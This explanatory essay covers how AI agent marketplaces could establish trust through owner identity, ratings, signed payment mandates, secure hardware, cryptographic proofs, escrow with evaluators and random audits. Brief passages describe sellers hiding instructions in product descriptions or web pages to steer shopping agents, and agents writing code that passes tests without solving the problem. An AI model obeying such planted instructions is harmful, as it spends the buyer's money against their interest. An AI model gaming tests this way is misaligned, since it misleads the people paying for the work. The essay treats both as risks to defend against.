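Software can't repay a customer or go to court, so some proposals attach each agent to a person or company that can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every agent entering a future agent market must have a permanent cryptographic identity in a central directory and be linked to a verified legal owner. If an agent created other agents, they would carry the same link.

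Verified ownership makes whitewashing harder, because complaints about one agent can count against the owner's next agent. It also makes exit fraud riskier, since victims know whom to sue. It makes Sybil attacks harder only if the rating system counts owners instead of agents.

Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to pass safety tests and repeat them as the tests improve. Before a high-risk job, an agent would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. Certification makes each new identity more expensive, and the stake reduces the gain from exit fraud. Safer agents may cost more to run, and careless competitors could undercut them, so the researchers want certificates to be valuable enough for certified agents to charge more.

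"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks banks use to confirm who is opening an account. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes similar requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He says an agent should be able to prove what it is and who deployed it, and the person it acts for should set limits on what it can do and be able to withdraw its authority at any time.

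These checks make it harder to impersonate a trusted company's agent or to spend someone's money without permission. They do little against a principal who honestly identifies an agent and then uses it to praise the principal's other agents.

Proof of personhood shows that each account belongs to a different person without necessarily revealing who that is. One such system, World, scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. The idea resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-only names, and it makes Sybil attacks and whitewashing harder.

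People can still sell or lend their proof of personhood, as some freelancers have done with their accounts. If each person charged $20, 100 fake reviewers would cost $2,000, compared with about 27 cents in rating fees on Base. That would deter someone promoting an agent that earns a few dollars, but not someone planning a $50,000 fraud. Proof of personhood alone also does little against exit fraud, because victims still don't know whom to pursue.

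### What identity checks cost

If a public ledger linked agents to their legal owners, competitors could see which services a company buys, and a person's purchases might reveal an illness. A marketplace could instead have an intermediary check the owner's identity and disclose it only after someone establishes fraud. Customers would then have to trust the intermediary to keep the identity secret and to disclose it when it should.

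Like entry fees, these checks would burden small developers most. If an identity check and certification cost $200, an agent selling one-cent summaries would need 20,000 sales to cover that expense alone. A market could exempt agents below a sales threshold, but a principal could then divide its business among many exempt agents.

Whoever checks identities also decides who may trade. A checker that also sold agents could delay approval for rivals or charge them more. Shikiar argues that no single company should control agent identity and that the industry should use open standards. The FIDO Alliance develops such standards, so it has an interest in this outcome. Still, open standards would make it easier for a rejected developer to apply to another checker.

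A verified owner can also cheat. The Bountiful Company was a well-known business when the FTC accused it of review hijacking, and the Amazon sellers who refunded fake reviewers were paid by Amazon through their accounts. Identification deters fraud only when someone is willing to act on it, and few victims would pursue a foreign company over a summary that cost one cent. It can also be unclear who is responsible when, for example, a translation agent makes an expensive mistake, because its principal can blame the model and the model's developer can blame the instructions.

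Anonymity makes enforcement harder. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 model resellers, 15 of them run by individuals whose identities were unclear, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. A customer who later discovered that a reseller had supplied a different model from the one advertised might have had nobody to complain to.

### Who keeps the score

Developers compete, so none is a neutral judge of the others' agents. A developer that ran the main rating service could rank its own agents first, or choose a scoring formula that favoured them. Agent Health Monitor suggests that rating services identify themselves and publish their methods, so that anyone with the same data can recalculate a score. It sells a rating service itself, but the proposal would make hidden favouritism easier to find.

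Even when a published scoring method is applied correctly, it gives a bad score if the ratings are fake. Publishing the method also helps people who want to manipulate the result. Gray Swan avoids giving them this help by keeping its test questions private, but outsiders can't repeat its tests exactly. A market could use both approaches, with a public formula for customer records and private tests for models, provided that the testing company doesn't depend on the developers it tests.

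Whoever runs the market also has to decide who may rate whom. Rival developers' agents have a reason to give each other bad ratings, but they may also be real customers, and sometimes the only ones able to recognise poor work. Excluding them would lose their ratings. A rating service could instead show them separately. If an agent averages 95 among its own developer's customers and 60 among everyone else's, a buyer should find out why before relying on the combined average of 78.

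Portable records would let an agent keep its ratings when it moves to another marketplace, which would weaken marketplaces' hold over sellers. But a marketplace that accepted other sites' scores would import their fake reviews and inflated ratings. An agent with a 98% score on a lenient site might also be worse than one with 90% on a strict site.

Goenka and colleagues' TessIndex keeps each outside score under the name of the registry it came from, even when the scores describe the same agent, so a buyer can give less weight to a lax registry. It also treats a match between two registries' records as provisional until there is proof that both records describe the same agent.

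Principals would bring their good records to a new marketplace and leave the bad ones behind. To prevent this, the marketplace must be able to find an agent's accounts elsewhere, including those its principal would rather not disclose. That requires an identity that works across marketplaces, which would let marketplaces combine complaints about a seller but also records of much of the seller's other business.

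## How a single transaction can be proved

A marketplace that can't see a seller's whole past may still be able to check the current sale. It needs per-transaction evidence to do this, meaning evidence about a single exchange, such as a payment record or a signed receipt, that others can check. Such evidence usually proves something narrow, and people often take it to prove more.

Suppose a company's agent pays another agent $5 to translate a contract. Five separate claims about this sale may be true or false:

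| Claim | In the example | Methods that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer authorised the purchase | The company let its agent spend $5 on a translation | Signed purchase mandates |
| The payment went through | The seller's wallet received $5 | Payment records |
| A given program ran | The advertised model processed this contract | Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, re-running the work |
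| A result arrived | The buyer's agent has the translated file | Signed records of web sessions, A402 |
| The result was good | The translation is accurate | An evaluator or an agreed test |

A company may approve a payment that never goes through, and a service may use the advertised model but still produce a bad translation. In their survey of agent payments, Zhang and colleagues list weak links between intention, payment and service among the main unsolved problems.

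### Authorisation: signed mandates

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, records the buyer's consent in signed files called mandates. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs a checkout listing the goods and the price. The shopping agent then prepares two mandates. One shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both are tied to a hash of the merchant's checkout, so if anyone changes the price afterwards, the hash will no longer match.

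If the user is present, they see the final checkout on a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than an AI model, and sign the mandates. If the user is absent, they will have signed limits in advance, such as "running shoes, size 42, under $100", together with the agent's public key. The agent later signs a specific checkout with its own key, and the merchant's software checks it against the limits.

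The AP2 specification gives no timings, but a computer can normally check signatures and hashes in a fraction of a second. The slow part is waiting for a person to approve. The merchant has to trust both the screen that showed the user the terms and either the user's key or a list of approved agent providers. An agent may not reuse an advance permission for a second checkout unless a merchant has rejected the first, and someone other than the agent has to enforce this rule because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

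A mandate can't show that the agent chose well, because the signatures protect the terms only after the agent has decided. A seller could hide instructions in a product description and persuade the agent to buy a poor pair of shoes for $99, within the user's limit. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which such hidden instructions changed the ranking of products in an AP2 shopping prototype.

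Mandates are more useful in a dispute because, together with the matching receipts, they show what the user approved and what the merchant offered. In UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the buyer-side signature also covers the merchant's signature, which makes it hard for either party to deny the terms later. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others.

### Payment: a record of who paid whom

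An x402 payment leaves a public record of the sender, recipient, amount and time. The payments that Ramji and colleagues studied cost an average of 1.7 cents each in fees. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time until a payment is final at about 13 seconds on the Solana blockchain and 13 minutes on Ethereum. A seller can act sooner if it accepts a small risk that the payment will fail. Both sides have to trust the blockchain and any facilitator they use to submit the payment.

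Whether the payment settles before or after the work is done determines who bears the risk. By default, x402's reference software checks the buyer's signed payment, does the work, settles the payment and then sends the result. Sun and colleagues ran this software on a test blockchain. In two tests they made the payment fail after the seller had checked it, and both times the seller did the work without getting paid. Settling before the work prevented this, but in both tests in which the service failed, the buyer paid and received nothing.

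They also found that a payment authorised for one service could unlock a different service at the same price. Making the buyer sign a description of the request along with the payment stopped this.

Even a correct record doesn't show what the money bought. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback files about early ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum. Only two pointed to a confirmed payment, and neither included a hash of the delivered work.

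### Execution: secure hardware

A secure processor can run a program in memory that it encrypts with keys the machine's operator doesn't have. When the program loads, the processor hashes it and signs an attestation, a report that contains the hash, using a key the chip's maker has certified. The buyer compares the hash with that of the program it expected, and can require the report to also include a hash of the result.

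Large AI models also need a graphics processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor each supply a report. The hardware encrypts data passing between them, and the graphics processor releases its session keys only after the reports pass the check.

This requires the least computation of any general way to prove that a program ran, because the program runs only once and at close to normal speed. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% on NVIDIA's earlier H100 processors.

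The buyer has to trust the chip makers, and someone has to determine what the program behind the hash does. If the translation agent rents its model from another company, an attestation of the agent's own program shows only that the agent sent the contract to that company. The company would need to supply a separate attestation of the model.

Researchers have also repeatedly broken the hardware's protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, cites the attacks BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites WireTap and Heracles. Several of these attacks require physical access to the machine, for example to place a device between the processor and its memory. In some cases, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran.

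Physical attacks matter more in a market than in many other uses, because the seller may own the machine. Designs often exclude them. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes attestations for large generative models, assumes the hardware is trustworthy and leaves out attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the graphics processor. *Proof of Cloud* instead proposes evidence that a machine is in a known data centre, where the seller can't easily open it. The buyer then has to trust the data centre's operator.

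### Execution: zero-knowledge proofs

A seller can also prove a computation mathematically. It publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes the model's weights (its internal numbers) without revealing them. After running the model, it produces a proof that the output follows from those weights and the buyer's input. The proof software turns the computation into a very large set of equations, and the buyer's software checks them at random points, where a false computation would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret during this check.

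With a cryptographic proof, the buyer doesn't have to trust the seller's hardware, but the proof takes much longer to produce than an attestation. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026), from November, reports between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters. For a job of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, that works out as

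32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second ≈ 15 to 24 seconds.

If the graphics processor costs $2 an hour, the proof adds about a cent. zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, partly because Sable runs on faster hardware. Sable also doesn't hide the weights yet. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them and takes a similar 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token on a larger model.

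Without a graphics processor, proofs are still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving that versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had processed just 16 tokens took between 104 and 526 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps proofs small by handling each layer of the model separately, so that each layer's proof takes up less than 4 kilobytes. But the time for the attention step, in which the model relates words to each other, grows with the model's width.

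*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a shortcut in which the seller commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The buyer sees only part of the computation, so this is closer to a spot check than a full proof.

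The buyer still has to trust the proof software and know that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. A seller that only rents its model can't make the proof on its own.

Connecting a proof to a payment can also introduce mistakes. In one early scheme, a buyer paid for a secret after seeing a proof that it was the right one. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli and colleagues showed that a buyer who chose the proof system's settings dishonestly could learn part of the secret without paying. In 2019 Georg Fuchsbauer showed that one proposed repair wasn't enough.

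### Execution: re-running the work

An approach that needs less computation is to accept the seller's result unless someone objects. The seller publishes the result with a deposit, and anyone can run the same program on the same input during a challenge period. If a challenger gets a different answer, the seller and challenger compare their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on. About 40 comparisons can narrow a trillion-step computation down to one step. A smart contract can run that step itself, and whoever got it wrong loses their deposit.

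When nobody objects, the seller pays little beyond the cost of publishing the result and locking up the deposit. The main drawback is the delay. Arbitrum, a network that uses this method to secure its transactions on Ethereum, allows about a week for challenges. A buyer who needs a translation today could use it at once, but the seller would wait a week for the money.

At least one honest challenger must also be watching, with enough money to take part. This is hard to ensure when cheating is rare. If re-running a job costs 1 cent and one result in 10,000 is false, a challenger breaks even only if each catch earns $100. If challengers give up because they find nothing, sellers can start cheating. TrueBit, an early design, addresses this by occasionally requiring sellers to submit wrong answers on purpose and rewarding the challengers who catch them.

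The same AI model can give slightly different numbers on different processors, so an honest seller and an honest challenger may disagree. To use this method, they have to agree on every rounding step in advance, as Sable does for its proofs.

### Delivery: signed records of web sessions

Many agents do their work on other companies' websites. An agent that books a flight, for example, can show the buyer a copy of the airline's confirmation, but it could have written the copy itself. A record of an ordinary encrypted web session doesn't prove the booking either, because the agent holds the session keys and can forge a convincing transcript afterwards.

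TLSNotary is a protocol for recording web sessions. When an agent books a flight with an airline, the protocol splits the agent's side of the session keys between the agent and a notary, so neither can forge a message from the airline by itself. The notary signs a commitment to the record without seeing its contents. The agent can later reveal only the relevant parts, such as the flight number, and keep the passenger's passport details hidden.

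*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) uses these records to decide when to release money from escrow. It records when the agent receives the task and the agent's calls to an AI model and outside services. A group of validators checks the records, and the escrow contract pays the agent if the records meet conditions set in advance. Otherwise, the user gets a refund.

TessPay's checks depend on the price of the job. Jobs under $10 mostly rely on a signed authorisation and a simple receipt, so a typical one-cent purchase would get the weakest checks. Jobs between $10 and $1,000 need a full notarised session. Those above $1,000 need several notaries or a hardware attestation, and TessPay can add a challenge period. Goenka and colleagues expect the middle tier to take "seconds to minutes", but they publish no measurements of speed or cost.

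The buyer has to trust that the notary isn't working with the agent and that the website's statements are true. A genuine booking confirmation can still be for the wrong flight. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no proofs can miss lazy or invented work, and leave quality checks for later.

They also present secure hardware as a defence against hidden instructions in the text an agent reads. This seems unlikely to help much, because an attested agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page is still running the program the buyer expected, so the attestation would be valid.

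### A402: payment, execution and delivery together

With most of these methods, either the buyer or the seller still has to go first and trust the other. Li and colleagues designed A402 so that the seller can't collect the money without revealing the result.

The buyer first locks some money, say $100, in a payment channel on a blockchain. A channel lets two parties make many payments by updating a signed record of how much of the money belongs to each. They use the blockchain only to open and close the channel. In A402, a program called the vault manages the channel for the buyer. The vault and the seller's service run in secure hardware, and each registers its public key, the hash of its code and an attestation beforehand.

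The translation then proceeds in four steps:

1. The vault sets aside $5 of the buyer's balance and sends the contract to the seller. If no valid reply arrives before a deadline, the $5 becomes available again.
2. The seller's program translates the contract inside the secure hardware. It then picks a random secret number, t, and encrypts the translation with it. It also produces an incomplete payment signature, which only t can complete. It sends the encrypted translation and the incomplete signature to the vault, along with a public value T, calculated from t, that doesn't reveal it.
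3. The vault uses T to check that t would complete the signature. It then signs its own approval of the payment.
4. The seller reveals t. The vault decrypts the translation, credits the seller with $5 and passes the translation to the buyer.

The seller might try to skip the last step and collect the money directly from the blockchain. To do so, it has to publish the completed signature, which gives away the secret. In simplified form, if the incomplete signature contains a number ŝ, the completed one contains

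s = ŝ + t.

The vault already has ŝ, so it can calculate t = s − ŝ and decrypt the translation.

The second step needs the hardware because, without it, the seller could encrypt a page of nonsense and the signatures would work just as well. The attested program ties t to a translation that the program produced.

Neither side can simply take the other's $5 or the translation, but each can still lose something if the other stops responding:

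| Last completed step | What the buyer can lose | What the seller can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vault sets aside $5 | Use of the $5 until the deadline | Nothing |
| Seller sends the encrypted translation | Time | The cost of the work |
| Vault approves the payment | Use of the channel, or $4.59 to force it closed | $4.67 to collect through the blockchain |
| Seller reveals t | The translation, if the vault fails before passing it on | $4.67, if the vault doesn't confirm the payment |

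The fees are Li and colleagues' estimates for Ethereum. Forcing the channel closed costs almost as much as this translation and far more than a one-cent summary, so a hostile seller could go silent after the vault's approval just to cause trouble. The buyer would still get back the rest of the $100 by closing the channel. The seller also has to watch the blockchain, because a buyer could try to close the channel with an old record that leaves out recent payments, and the seller would have a limited time to submit a newer one.

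The last row shows a gap in the guarantee. Li and colleagues define the fair exchange as between the vault and the seller, so the buyer depends on the vault to deliver the translation. They suggest running several copies of the vault for this reason.

In tests, A402 took between 341 and 370 milliseconds per request and handled up to 2,875 requests a second. The seller waited 200 milliseconds instead of running a real model, so the network and the protocol together added about 140 to 170 milliseconds. All the parts ran on one powerful server with simulated network delays, and the blockchains were test networks.

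Opening and closing an A402 channel on Ethereum would cost $3.35, however many requests it carries. Li and colleagues put the cost of x402 at 90 cents plus 94 cents per request, so A402 would be cheaper from the third request onwards, and 100 requests would cost $3.35 instead of $95.02. If buyers pool their money in the vault, A402's cost would fall to $2.05, and outsiders couldn't see who is paying whom.

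However, A402 assumed much higher fees than agents have recently paid. At the average x402 fee of 1.7 cents, a $3.35 channel would need almost 200 requests to pay for itself, though A402 could move to a cheaper network.

Li and colleagues exclude weaknesses in the secure hardware from their analysis. Their prototype ran on AMD SEV-SNP, which researchers have attacked. A seller who extracted the right keys could send encrypted nonsense and collect payment for it. Even with perfect hardware, A402 shows only that the agreed program produced the translation, which may still be bad.

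### Quality: the agreed test of success

Proof that a program ran shows that the task was done only if the proved statement includes the agreed test of success. Sun and colleagues give the example of a buyer who pays an agent to sort the list 3, 1, 1, 2. If the test checks only that the output is in ascending order, the agent could return 1, 2, 3 and the proof would still be valid, although one of the 1s is missing. The test must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including duplicates.

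The payment must also depend on that proof. An escrow contract that stores a valid proof but releases the money on someone's signature doesn't protect the buyer. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce, including x402, AP2 and A402. None fully guaranteed that accepted work met the task's requirements. Seven guaranteed it only under extra conditions, such as trusting the hardware or an evaluator, and five didn't guarantee it at all.

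Nobody can write a complete formula for what makes a translation good, so someone has to judge each one. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for escrow with an evaluator. The buyer creates a job, names the evaluator and sets an expiry date. After agreeing a price with the seller, the buyer puts the money in the contract. The seller then submits a reference to the finished work, usually a hash. From that point, only the evaluator can approve the work, which pays the seller, or reject it, which refunds the buyer. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

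The evaluator can be a third party, a program or the buyer. A buyer who is also the evaluator can take the translation, reject it and get the money back. A third party chosen by the buyer could reject good work as a favour to the buyer, or leave the seller unpaid by staying silent. It could also take a bribe from the seller to approve bad work. The draft doesn't require a deposit from the evaluator or provide for appeals. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs, so the buyer may still have to rely on a reputation score, in this case the evaluator's.

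Sun and colleagues estimate how large a deposit would deter bribes. If a false approval is worth g to the seller, t evaluators must approve, and each false vote has a probability q of being punished, each evaluator has to risk more than

g/(tq).

For a $1,000 job with three evaluators and a 50% chance of punishment, each evaluator would need to deposit $667. If the chance is 10%, the deposit rises to $3,333. For a translation, proving that an evaluator was dishonest and not just mistaken may be so hard that no practical deposit is enough. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one proposal combines deposits with random assignment of evaluators, so that the buyer can't choose a friendly one.

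AI models can evaluate work cheaply and quickly, but they make many mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models 120 answers that people had rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 weaker answers and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. The larger Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 weaker answers and failed to approve 25 good ones. The human ratings are a matter of opinion, so not every disagreement is a model error.

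Requiring approval from both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B didn't help much, since 17 of the 19 weaker answers still passed. The other two failed only because Gemma didn't return a usable verdict. The researchers later ran the models' verdicts through ERC-8183 escrows. All 3,840 payments and refunds followed the verdicts correctly, which meant the contracts paid for bad answers that the models had approved.

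Programs do better when the test is exact. In another experiment, agents had to calculate the hash of a document, which anyone can check. An evaluator with full discretion could approve all 12 wrong submissions and block half of the 16 correct ones. The researchers set up these cases to show what the contract permits, not to measure how often evaluators misbehave. When a program checked the hash and the seller could start the check, sellers were paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the wrong ones. The check used 3 to 21 times as much blockchain computation as a simple approval. At the Ethereum prices that Li and colleagues assumed, it would cost about $10 to $68, compared with $3.26 for a simple approval.

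The buyer and seller of a translation could agree on a grading model in advance and require proof of its grade before the escrow releases payment. Nobody could bribe the grader, and if the seller could run it, nobody could block payment by withholding a grade. But the seller could run the grader privately and keep rewriting a bad translation until it passed.

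## When proof of a transaction does better than a score

Marketplaces, encrypted messaging services and lenders all found that records of past conduct did not protect them enough. They added refunds, escrow, public logs, collateral and direct checks, and most also kept some form of reputation system.

### Refunds and escrow

eBay's buyer guarantee promises a refund if an item never arrives or doesn't match its description. A buyer who can't settle the problem with the seller can ask eBay to decide, using evidence about that one sale. If eBay sides with the buyer, it refunds the price and tries to recover the money from the seller.

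In *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan studied what happened when eBay added this protection to a marketplace that already gave its best sellers a badge. Buyers paid a smaller premium for the badge, as one would expect if they had less to fear from sellers without it. Sellers' quality improved, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The researchers estimate that total welfare, the combined gain from trading on the site, rose by 2.9%.

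Guarantees can also backfire. Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay, began refunding cheated buyers in October 2001, up to 3,000 yuan per sale, which covered 98% of sales in full. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped covering the first 100 yuan. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) used these changes in *More Trusting, Less Trust?* to compare sales with more and less protection. Full protection reduced a seller's chance of positive feedback by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 54%. Sellers also received more official warnings, fewer listings ended in a sale, and product categories with more protection grew more slowly.

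Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers will pay more. The higher prices make cheating more profitable and attract more dishonest sellers. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they had to assume that protection didn't change how often satisfied buyers left positive feedback.

The difference between the two sites may come from who paid for the fraud. Eachnet's buyers and sellers exchanged money off the site, so Eachnet had no payment to take back. It refunded buyers itself and warned sellers without fining them, though it banned them after three warnings. This kind of guarantee protects buyers but doesn't make fraud much less profitable.

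Taobao's owner, Alibaba, acted as a middleman for payments instead. Few Chinese shoppers had credit cards that would let them dispute a payment, and sales often stalled because neither side wanted to go first. Lizhi Liu, who studies Chinese e-commerce, describes the system in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, held the buyer's money until the buyer had received the product and was satisfied. If either side complained, Alipay froze the payment during an investigation. Juries of ordinary users voted on some disputes.

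Ratings remained central on Taobao even though escrow protected buyers' payments, because buyers still had to choose among millions of sellers. *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style* (Liu and Weingast, 2018) describes a lifetime score for each trader and a separate six-month rating of sellers for accurate descriptions, service and shipping time.

Ratings also kept their value on darknet markets, where buyers can't go to court. When Evolution's operators vanished with their customers' money in 2015, its sellers had to start again elsewhere, and their ratings fell by about 9%. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) uses this forced drop to separate the effect of ratings from other differences between sellers. Higher ratings led to significantly higher prices, even though escrow was available. Escrow can hold the money until a parcel arrives, but buyers presumably also cared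 about purity and discreet packaging.

### Public key logs, collateral and bank statements

Encrypted messaging services avoid PGP's key signing by handing out users' keys themselves. But the service, or someone who has broken into it, could give Bob a false key for Alice and read his messages to her. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced a defence called key transparency in 2023. The service records every user's keys in a log that it can't rewrite without leaving a trace. Alice's phone checks that the log lists only her own keys under her name, and Bob's phone checks that the key he received matches the log. Auditors can check that the service hasn't altered old entries.

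The log lets Alice discover a false key, though it doesn't prevent one. With PGP, she had to judge how carefully Bob checks passports, which few people wanted to do. With the log, her phone can compare two keys exactly, in the background, using very little computing power.

Key signing survives in groups that want to know who somebody is. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, still asks applicants to have their keys signed by existing developers. Developers could use a log to check that an applicant's key hasn't changed, but not that anyone has met the applicant.

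Lenders have long used collateral to limit their losses from bad borrowers. Ignoring selling costs, a bank that lends $240,000 against a $300,000 house can recover its money even if the house loses a fifth of its value. But seizing a house is slow and expensive, so the bank still checks the borrower's credit score and charges more if the score is low.

Some lenders also ask to see an applicant's bank account records. Someone with no credit file can then show two years of regular wages and on-time rent. This is still a record of past conduct, but the lender gets it from the bank, so a stranger's credit card history can't improve it. In 2019 the research group FinRegLab found that such data predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores, and that combining the two often predicted it better than either alone.

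Newcomers can use collateral to build a reputation. With a secured credit card, a borrower might deposit $300 and receive a $300 limit. The bank risks little, and the borrower's payments go into their credit file. A new AI agent could do the same by accepting full escrow on its first jobs.

### When checking the work is enough

Evidence about a single job can replace a score when three conditions hold:

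- The buyer and seller can specify success in advance.
- Someone can check the result before the payment becomes final.
- The check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

Alibaba's Trade Assurance depends on the buyer and supplier specifying success in their contract. It protects a business buyer's advance payment if the supplier misses the agreed shipping date or quality requirements. A steel buyer who didn't specify the required thickness would have little basis for a claim about it.

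For the cost, suppose a share p of results is bad, each bad result costs the buyer L, and the check catches a share d of them. The check is worth buying if its cost c satisfies

c < p × d × L.

If 4% of translations are bad, each bad one causes $100 of damage, and a check catches three quarters of them, the buyer should pay up to $3 to check each translation. The damage, L, can be far more than the translation's price.

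A data query can meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent pays one cent for yesterday's closing exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. The parties can name the currencies, date and source in advance. If the source signs its data, the buyer's software can check the signature almost instantly, and escrow can hold the cent until it does. The check might not be worth a dollar if the agent wants the rate for a chart, but it would be if the agent is about to convert $100,000, since a 1% error would cost $1,000. A valid signature shows only what the source published, so the buyer still relies on the source's reputation for accuracy.

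Proof also works well for a code change with tests. The buyer can put $50 in escrow and release it when the new code passes. If the seller knows the tests, though, its agent may write code that passes them without solving the problem. The buyer can keep some tests secret and publish their hash beforehand, which proves to the seller that the buyer didn't change them later. Tests still reveal little about whether code is hard to maintain, and they wouldn't normally catch a deliberate backdoor like the one in xz. A buyer therefore has good reason to care who wrote a change to a login system.

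Evidence covers only part of what the buyer of a research report wants. A program can confirm that the sources exist and that the quotations match. A reviewer can check a sample of the claims, but if 5 claims out of 100 are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one only about 42% of the time. Checking claims won't reveal an important study the report leaves out. To find that, the reviewer has to repeat much of the research. The buyer could pay part of the price for a report that passes the mechanical checks, but would have to rely on the seller's record for the rest.

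Long-running work with private data fails the conditions most clearly. Suppose a small company lets an agent manage its email and invoices for six months. The company can't list in advance everything a good assistant should do, and withholding the last month's fee won't undo the leak of a customer list. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, adds that such an agent may rely on outside models, data providers and other agents, so somebody has to verify that every important step stayed within the owner's instructions.

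Evidence can still reduce the risk. Secure hardware can show which program received the data, and signed logs can show which messages it sent through approved channels. Neither rules out that a copy of the data left by another route. The company would do better to restrict what the agent can read and send, require approval for large payments, and choose a principal it can sue.

### Checking a one-cent purchase

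Protection often has a minimum price. eBay now charges buyers on its French and Italian sites a protection fee that starts at €0.10 an item plus 7% of the first €20, according to Shopifreaks' *eBay ends private seller fees on its French and Italian sites* (2026). That comes to €1.50 on a €20 item. The fee also replaces charges that private sellers used to pay, so it covers more than the guarantee. But the fixed part alone would be ten times the price of a one-cent item.

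AI agents have the same problem. Ramji and colleagues, who designed Anduin, cite minimum charges of about $1 to have an evaluator check a job, while the median x402 payment is one cent. Nobody would pay $1 to check every one-cent summary, but a marketplace could check a random sample.

If it checks one job in 1,000, checking costs a tenth of a cent per job. A seller who cheats gains one cent and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a check. If a share q of jobs is checked, cheating stops being profitable only when the penalty P satisfies

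P ≥ 0.01/q,

which here is $10, or 1,000 times the price of the job. Checking more often allows a smaller penalty but costs more:

| Jobs checked | Cost of checking per job | Penalty if checks catch every fraud | Penalty if checks catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.01 | $1 | $2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.001 | $10 | $20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.0001 | $100 | $200 |

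A $10 penalty is enough only if the evaluator recognises every bad job it checks, the seller can't tell which jobs it will check, and the marketplace always collects the penalty. If the evaluator recognises half of the bad jobs it checks and the marketplace collects 80% of the penalties, the penalty has to be $25.

Collecting the penalties may be the hardest part. Suppose a seller has deposited $10, makes 1,000 sales an hour, and learns the result of each check a day later. By the time the first result arrives, it could have cheated 24,000 times and taken $240. The marketplace would have checked about 24 of those sales, so the seller would owe about $240 in penalties, but its deposit would cover only one penalty. The marketplace could require a $240 deposit or pay sellers a day late, which would hold back the same amount.

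A large penalty also makes the evaluator's mistakes expensive. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 9B failed to approve 19 of 48 answers that people had rated good enough. At that error rate, an honest seller would lose an average of 0.001 × 19/48 × $10, or about 0.4 cents, on each one-cent job. The marketplace would need a better evaluator to confirm each failure before taking the seller's money. The better evaluator would cost more, but the marketplace would rarely need it if most sellers are honest.

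Reputation can provide some of the penalty. If an honest seller earns a fifth of a cent on each sale, losing 5,000 future sales costs it $10. A seller that expects to make more sales than that has a reason to be honest even without a deposit, as long as buyers see the failed check and the seller can't return under a new name. Random checks work best when the results are public, because one $1 check can then inform thousands of buyers who would never have paid for their own.

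### What a record can still tell a buyer

A buyer has to choose a seller before there is any work to check. An agent that wants a one-cent summary could try several sellers and compare the results, but an agent with a $1,000 job can't hire every candidate because each attempt takes time, even if escrow would refund every failure. Sellers' records can narrow the list of candidates, and escrow or a test can then protect the buyer from a bad choice.

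Past work is also worth checking when quality depends on taste. Two accurate translations of a novel can differ greatly in how well they read, and there is no agreed test of which is better. Ratings from readers whose preferences are similar to the buyer's are more useful here than proof that a particular model ran.

Records can also show diligence that nobody thought to specify. A careless translator can pass a test by correctly translating two contract clauses that contradict each other, but a careful one might also notice the contradiction and ask about it. A single job may not reveal this difference, but former clients may have noticed it over many jobs.

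Some faults appear only after the seller has been paid from escrow. A mistranslated liability clause may do no harm until the companies go to court three years later. The buyer could hold back part of the payment for three years, but honest sellers would also have to wait for their money. A rating service can instead accept late reports and show them prominently. This helps later customers, but the victim still needs a warranty or a principal who can pay for the loss.

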